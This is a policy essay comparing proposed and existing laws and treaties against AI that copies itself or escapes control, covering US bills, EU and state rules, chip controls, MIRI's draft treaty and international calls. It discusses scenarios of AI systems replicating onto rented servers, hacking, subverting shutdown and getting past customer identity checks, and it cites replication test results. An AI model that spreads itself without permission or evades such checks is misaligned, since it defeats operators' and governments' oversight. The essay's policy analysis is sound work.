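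New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 treated an escape of model weights as a safety incident that developers might have to report. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that made the law similar to California's.

The table compares the two American bans whose terms are best known with these three laws:

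| Text | Systems covered | Is replication named? | Who is liable | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait; a pause for those above 10^25 operations | Not among the five reported traits | Any person or company, if at least reckless | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Introduced in September 2026 |
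| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that improve themselves or change their own goals or controls | No, though it plans controls against escape | Staff who disable safeguards; anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system | Criminal penalties, length not announced | Announced in September 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which it regulates but does not ban | Yes, in the preamble and the code | Developers, if at least negligent | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | In force |
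| California's act of 2025 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which it regulates but does not ban | No | Mainly developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue; no proof of intent needed | 1 million dollars per violation | In force |
| New York's act of 2025 | Much the same as California's | No | Much the same as in California | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations | Signed; in effect from January 2027 |

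### Backups, extra servers and escaped copies

Ordinary software copies itself all the time. Companies back up their models' weights every night. When demand rises, a scaling program starts more copies of the model on more servers, and it shuts them down when demand falls. A law against AI systems that "copy themselves" would need to exempt such routine copying.

The American bans do so mostly by accident, because they were written about other abilities. The table applies them, and the European rules, to this ordinary copying and to the three ways in which an AI might spread:

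| Case | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human Control Over AI Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company backs up its model | Copying is no offence, but possessing the model is if it has a precursor trait | Not covered | Not covered |
| A scaling program starts more copies | The same | Not covered, if the agency has licensed the model | Not covered |
| A person releases an AI that breaks into computers | Covered, because the system can hack | Covered if the person knows that the system is unauthorized | The developer must assess the risk beforehand; the person who releases it usually has no duties |
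| An AI copies itself onto rented servers | Covered only if the system has a precursor trait, such as the ability to deceive | Outside the ban; the rules against escape may apply to the laboratory | The developer must assess the risk beforehand |
| An AI breaks into computers and nobody intended it | Covered if somebody recklessly built or kept a system that can hack | Covered if an employee had disabled a safeguard | The developer must report a serious incident and may face a fine |

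The bill from Sanders and Casar covers accidents best. Building or keeping a banned system would itself be the offence, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to enter a computer. They would presumably have to show that the person who built or kept the system consciously ignored the risk that it had a forbidden trait. This would often be easy to prove against a large company, since developers test their models for hacking and publish the results. But that also gives companies a reason to test less, because prosecutors could use the results against them.

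The hardest case is still a system that copies itself onto rented servers. If it pays its bills and copies itself unchanged, it does not improve itself, and it may not have to hack anything or change its own controls. A system able to open accounts and manage money could probably also deceive people, so the precursor ban might apply anyway. But the charge would then be for a general ability that the system may not have used, and the copying would be irrelevant.

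Van Beek's wording for the moratorium would cover replication directly, but it refers to systems with self-replication "capabilities". Almost any good AI agent with access to a server can copy a file and start a program, and companies and testers use agents for this work. A ban on the capability would therefore cover agents that never make an unauthorized copy.

A narrower rule could prohibit an AI system from installing a running copy of itself without its operator's permission. Backups and scaling would be legal, since the operator has ordered them. Hacking laws depend instead on whether the target computer's owner gave permission, which is why they don't cover an AI that copies itself to a rented server. The narrower rule would not cover an operator who deliberately tells an AI to spread, so lawmakers would need a second offence for that.

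### The objection that the bills would ban today's AI

Reason mainly objects that the bill from Sanders and Casar would ban systems that people already use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, in which they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are precursor traits, so by the sponsors' own account the leading laboratories already have systems the bill would ban.

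The bill covers systems that "greatly" accelerate research, but Reason points out that it also covers those that "automate" research, without the qualifier "greatly". Whether today's AI "greatly" accelerates research is debatable. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

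The trait of deceiving humans is even broader. The poker program Libratus beat four professional players in 2017, partly by bluffing, and few people think it was a step toward superintelligence. A court might exclude such a program because the bill says the traits "could lead to" superintelligence, but developers would not know until a judge ruled. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. This rule serves the same purpose as the principle of legality.

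Some people who want strict rules also object. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, could accept a pause of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the proposal because its ban was permanent and applied to only one country. He wrote on 3 September, before the sponsors had published the bill, but its ban on superintelligence is still permanent. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

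The sponsors answer that the bill is narrower than it sounds. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described the pause as temporary, lasting until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Casar also rejected voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders thinks it would be irresponsible to let the industry build more advanced products when its leaders admit that they are losing control.

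This is a good answer to the complaint about the pause, which leaves smaller systems alone and would eventually end. It doesn't address the precursor ban, which is the part that covers today's models and has no such limits in the published descriptions. The sponsors' earlier summary suggests that, for existing systems, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands. Anthropic or OpenAI could perhaps retrain a closed model to remove such capabilities, but nobody can retrain the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and each of those people would possess a forbidden system.

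The sponsors could reply that prosecutors would not pursue hobbyists, and in most cases that is surely true. Under the Philippine law of 2000, office workers who had opened an infected e-mail also depended on prosecutors' good sense, but they did not risk 20 years in prison, as the hobbyists would.

### Acting before the harm

These bills are broad partly because they are meant to apply before any damage is done. Even if the Philippines had passed its hacking law before ILOVEYOU, the police would have had to wait until the worm damaged somebody's files. A law that applies earlier cannot define the offence by its results, so it has to define it by what a system can do or what its developer has neglected to do.

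Sanders and Casar's bill would apply earliest, as soon as someone pays for or starts building a banned system. Khanna's licences would apply before training, and the Future of Life Institute's tests before use. The European rules also require precautions before any harm. But all of these measures depend on the authorities knowing about the system, which is much easier when a large company builds it in a data centre than when a student builds it in a bedroom.

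Banning possession would also ease the problem of retroactive punishment, because keeping a banned item after the law takes effect is a new act. In Samuels v. McCurdy (1925), the US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in the case of a Georgia man who had bought his liquor legally before the state banned possessing it. A laboratory that kept a banned model could not defend itself by showing that it had trained the model before the ban. If the Philippine Congress had banned possessing a worm in its Act of June 2000, the Bureau could have charged Onel de Guzman for any copy he still had that summer, provided it found the computer his mother had hidden.

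## How many countries a worldwide ban would have to cover

A worldwide ban on running AI that copies itself would depend on almost every country, because a small model can run on an ordinary computer. Training the most powerful models takes chips, factories and data centres that few places have, so a ban on that would depend mainly on a handful of countries. The American and British bills rely largely on diplomacy to bring in the rest of the world, and diplomats would need to know which of the two bans they were asking other governments to join.

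### The least regulated country

The ILOVEYOU case seems to show that a worldwide ban is only as strong as the law in the least regulated country. Britain and the United States had laws against computer worms, but computers there still lost files, and the suspect lived in a country with no law against releasing one. At the end of 2025, 59 members of the United Nations still lacked most of the standard computer offences, so the same thing could happen again.

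Onel de Guzman lived in Manila and wanted free Internet access, so his case does not show that offenders seek out countries with weak laws. A gap in the law can therefore matter in any country where somebody has a computer and a motive, even if the government has no wish to shelter hackers. But closing the gap only makes it possible to punish people afterwards. Jan de Wit released his worm in 2001 even though the Netherlands had a good law at the time.

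A more recent example suggests the opposite. At the beginning of 2026, Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, was producing sexualized fake images of real people. According to Just Security, each country responded under its own law and at its own pace, while Grok kept making the images for users elsewhere. The article attributes this to the lack of any channel for a quick joint response. The Budapest Convention has a 24-hour contact network, but only parties to the convention can use it, and only for police work.

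Grok, however, ran on one company's computers, so an effective order against xAI in the United States could have stopped it everywhere, whereas nobody could have shut down every copy of ILOVEYOU at once. For a service like Grok, action by one country may be enough if that country can enforce an order against the company.

### Who controls the chips

The argument that a few countries would be enough depends on hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would halt the development of more capable AI by controlling the chips used to train it (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). MIRI is an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

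The supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML produces. These companies are based in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. The chips also need special fast memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. If those four governments worked together, they could cut off most of the supply of new chips to everyone else. But China makes some AI chips itself, so the four governments could not simply impose a ban on it.

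The chips already in use are also concentrated in a few countries. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about three quarters of the computing power of known AI supercomputers was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and companies have built many more since. The exact shares are uncertain, but there is little doubt that the United States and China have the most computing power.

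The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Countries would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations, so someone who hid a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

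Even so, Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries". They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly all other states through influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. A few countries could therefore start and enforce a ban on training, but the others would still have to comply.

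Taiwan is especially hard to cover because most states do not recognize it and it cannot join most treaties. Under the draft, Taiwan would declare itself bound, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under a separate arrangement with the United States.

The people who train a model may also be far from the chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft would make each of the three governments responsible for what happens on its own territory.

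### Why the number of countries grows

Chip controls work only while a dangerous model needs many chips. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations to train today would need 10^22 in a little more than four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without asking permission. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress at once.

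The draft treaty would therefore restrict research on training methods as well as chips. According to the proposal, continued progress would eventually make home computers dangerous, and governments probably could not monitor those computers and would be wrong to try.

Open-weight models weaken chip controls sooner, because their users don't have to train a model themselves. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues concede that stopping people from using these models is not feasible, and would ban only large modifications to them.

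Open models are not far behind closed ones at self-replication. In Palisade's replication test, Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded about five times as often as Claude Opus 4, a leading closed model from roughly a year earlier, but less than half as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

Qwen3.6-27B is also cheap to run. People commonly compress models like it to four bits per parameter, which would reduce its weights to about 14 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a good gaming graphics card. The hardware in Anthropic's experiment with television boxes cost about 825 dollars in total, roughly a six-hundredth of the price of the cluster that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored.

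Small models cannot yet spread by themselves reliably, but export controls on data-centre chips will do little to slow their progress, because people already have the hardware to run these models at home.

### Training, release and running copies

A law could apply when a developer trains a model, when somebody publishes its weights, or when copies run. The countries that matter are different each time:

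| What the ban covers | What a person needs | Countries that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Thousands of AI chips in a data centre | The United States and China, with Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as suppliers |
| Publishing a model's weights | A trained model and an Internet connection | Every country with a capable developer, including China, the United States and France |
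| Running copies on rented servers | Money and an account | Countries where cloud companies have their offices and servers |
| Running copies on other people's computers | A downloaded model and one computer | Nearly all |

A ban on publishing weights would have to cover only a few countries, but it would fail if even one of them allowed publication. If France and the United States forbade their companies to release a model that can replicate, and China allowed it, people everywhere could still download a Chinese one. China's agreement matters most at the moment, because Qwen and GLM are both Chinese. The ban would also have to take effect before such a model is released, because no government can recall copies people have already saved.

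A ban would be somewhat easier to enforce on rented servers. A cloud company that notices an AI copying itself can act wherever the customer lives, so a rule in the company's home country can affect customers in many other countries. Some customers would probably move to smaller providers elsewhere, though.

ILOVEYOU most resembles an AI that spreads across other people's computers. De Guzman needed only one computer and a telephone line, because his victims' machines spread the worm. No control over hardware would have stopped him. The police needed an offence, a warrant and evidence in the country where he lived. If someone released an AI system in a similar way, they would need the same wherever the suspect was.

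The worm was a short text file that ran on almost any Windows machine with Outlook. An AI model takes up many gigabytes and needs a fairly powerful computer, so fewer machines could run it. But de Guzman had to write his program, whereas somebody releasing a replicating AI could download nearly all of it.

MIRI's treaty would do little about this last case. MIRI says that controlling how people run existing models would take "more invasive measures" than controlling training, and it chose to concentrate on training. The largest cluster that could escape monitoring under the draft has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of about 90 compressed copies of Qwen3.6-27B. In MIRI's summary, none of the treaty's fifteen articles deals specifically with AI that copies itself.

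### What campaigners and governments have proposed

The idea of an international rule against replication is older than the current bills. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They were not speaking for their governments.

A much larger group made a more general appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people now support it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The group asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). With less than a month left, there is no sign of such an agreement.

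In its press release, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign cites the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents and says governments should back the prohibitions with enforcement. Neither is a very encouraging precedent for enforcement. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention obliges its members to prohibit such weapons at home, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining. The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding.

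A year later, a follow-up called *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) asked countries to limit recursive self-improvement. Like most of the American bills, it focuses more on AI that improves itself than on AI that spreads.

On 21 September 2026, heads of state and government from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By the next day the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders call on companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification.

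None of this obliges a country to do anything. The first signatories include the Netherlands, which matters because ASML is based there, but not the United States, China or South Korea. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the statement, but in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) he called for binding oversight and for investment in hardware that could verify a later deal between China and the United States.

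Other lawyers start from existing law. Five days before the leaders' statement, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the warnings from technology executives require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A separate article on Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology without a new treaty.

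A duty of care could be one useful rule of this kind. According to Just Security, states arguably have such a duty when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. It would bind every country, including those that refuse to sign a treaty. But states would owe this duty to each other, and it would not create a crime that a prosecutor could charge a person with. It would hardly have helped against the Philippines in 2000, because the country did not know about the worm beforehand and investigated promptly afterwards.

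The proposals compare as follows with the two cybercrime treaties, which are the only ones here that exist to create matching crimes:

| Instrument | Must states pass matching criminal laws? | What happens to states that stay out? |
|---|---|---|
| Red Lines call, 2025 | No; it asks governments to negotiate prohibitions | Left to the negotiations |
| Leaders' statement, 2026 | No | Nothing, though they may still sign |
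| Existing international law | No, but it arguably requires care | Nobody can stay out |
| MIRI's draft treaty | It requires penalties for forbidden research and a ban on large training runs | No AI chips, then sanctions and, in the last resort, force |
| Budapest Convention and UN Convention against Cybercrime | Yes, for attacks on computers and data; neither names replicating AI | The treaty does not bind them |

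MIRI's draft is by far the strictest. It would require every member to set up an agency to enforce the research ban and to pass any laws needed to impose penalties, though not necessarily prison terms. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), found that most other initiatives have relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

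A strict treaty would be of little use without the United States and China, and it is hard to tell how close they are to agreeing. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralized international control of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. In July 2026 all 193 UN members met in Geneva for a first global dialogue on governing AI. That month Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as drifting apart, while GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) described them as beginning to agree about catastrophes. Both may be right, since governments can share a fear without trusting each other enough to act on it.

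### What could replace universal membership

Countries that want a ban could try to proceed without the others. They could apply their own laws abroad, put conditions on their exports, or offer a model law for other countries to copy.

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is the easiest to enact but often the hardest to use, because the country still has to get custody of the suspect. Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the act is a crime in both countries, and this requirement prevented de Guzman's extradition. Many countries now have a matching offence for an AI system that breaks into computers, but if the system only rented servers, a country without a ban on replication would have no matching offence. The foreign ban could then be enforced only against people who travel.

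Victims who sue have a similar problem. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that liability rules tied to one territory are increasingly inadequate for AI because the harm crosses borders so easily. It examines alternatives from areas such as nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries. These comparisons help when a known company caused the damage, but an escaped copy of an open-weight model may have no operator or fixed location.

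Conditions on supply have more force. MIRI's draft would let only member countries own or operate large numbers of AI chips, so a country that refused inspection would lose access to them. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, considered a milder version for AI models, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A government that wanted such access might well ban self-replicating AI in return.

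This gives the supplying countries influence over governments, but not over a student with a downloaded model. It can also conflict with getting China to agree. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed both slowing China down with export controls and making a deal with it. The two proposals are compatible if the United States is willing to lift the controls in exchange for a deal. If it intends to keep them whatever China does, the controls give China no incentive to sign and encourage it to make its own chips.

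A narrower rule could require cloud companies to check who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024. They would help investigators find whoever rented the server a copy ran on. But passing identity checks is one of the tasks the UK AI Security Institute tests models on, so a capable system might get through a weak check.

The third possibility is a model law, like the UN text behind the Philippine Electronic Commerce Act. This would work better for rules on copying than for rules on training, because copying mainly needs to be an offence in many countries, defined in roughly the same words. Many countries have used the Budapest Convention as a model without joining it.

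Model laws spread slowly, though, unless countries gain something by adopting them. Völkerrechtsblog contrasts the European Union's privacy regulation, which many countries imitated because it affected their access to the European market, with its AI Act, which has so far had little such influence abroad. A ban on replicating AI would not by itself give countries access to any market. Countries are still adopting computer-crime laws 25 years after ILOVEYOU, and open-weight models are improving much faster than those laws are spreading.

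Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that democracies weaken their claim to make rules if other countries have no part in writing them. This objection to a small coalition matters more for a ban on self-replicating AI than for chip controls, because a coalition can withhold chips from a resentful government but needs that government's police to search a flat.

### The case against a worldwide ban

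Critics doubt that anyone could check whether countries complied with a ban. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* says there is no credible way to verify claims about training runs or a model's abilities, which makes treaties hard to sustain. But Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on developing and deploying the leading models.

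Martin and Kelly seem closer to the truth about training, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can check the chips in person. Scher and colleagues admit that remote monitoring is not yet secure, so inspectors would have to stay on site continuously or the owners would have to switch the chips off. The critics are right about copies on home computers. The only thorough check would be to monitor what people do on their own machines, and few who value their privacy would accept that.

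Some objections to MIRI's draft treaty are about the power it would give the United States and China. Each would have a veto over the treaty's technical body, and their inspectors would decide who may train even a medium-sized model. Other countries could join but could not outvote them. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. That is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is near, but it does not justify the same powers for a treaty whose only purpose is to stop AI from copying itself.

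Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes, instead of a ban, a single international project with a monopoly on developing AI of human-level generality, and rules to keep the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The model is Intelsat, the organization through which many countries once shared communications satellites. This would spread the benefits and control more widely, but it has the same difficulty with open-weight models, since a monopoly on building new systems does not stop people from copying existing ones.

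A ban on training would also harm ordinary people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI abilities and would impose losses on industry and financial markets, and they expect it might have to last for decades. They would exempt narrower work such as medical AI and self-driving cars, but nobody can say which treatments a more general model would have found in the meantime. Whether people think the ban is worth these losses will depend on whether they put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or near zero, and the number of countries it must cover doesn't settle that disagreement.

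The possible use of force is harder to accept. MIRI's treaty would allow members to attack facilities that are developing superintelligence, either after other means have failed or in an emergency. MIRI presents this as a way to avoid war, because governments that feel threatened might attack anyway and the treaty gives them alternatives to try first. But a government's intelligence about what some computers were doing could be wrong. For a replicating AI, there might be no sensible target, since the copies could be in thousands of homes in friendly countries.

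*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) questions whether international law is the right instrument for AI, even if some international governance is desirable. The few governments and companies that control the chips could instead govern training through an arrangement among themselves, which might not need a treaty at first. Such an arrangement would not work for copying, because the next person to release a self-spreading program could be in any country.

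Most of these objections weigh less against a narrow agreement requiring each country to punish people who release an AI to copy itself without permission. It would not take away chips, stop medical research or give any government a veto over another. Like the Budapest Convention, it would not need inspectors, because the police would act after a release, as they do with other crimes. But for the same reason, it would not prevent the first release. It would also need far more members than a treaty on chips.
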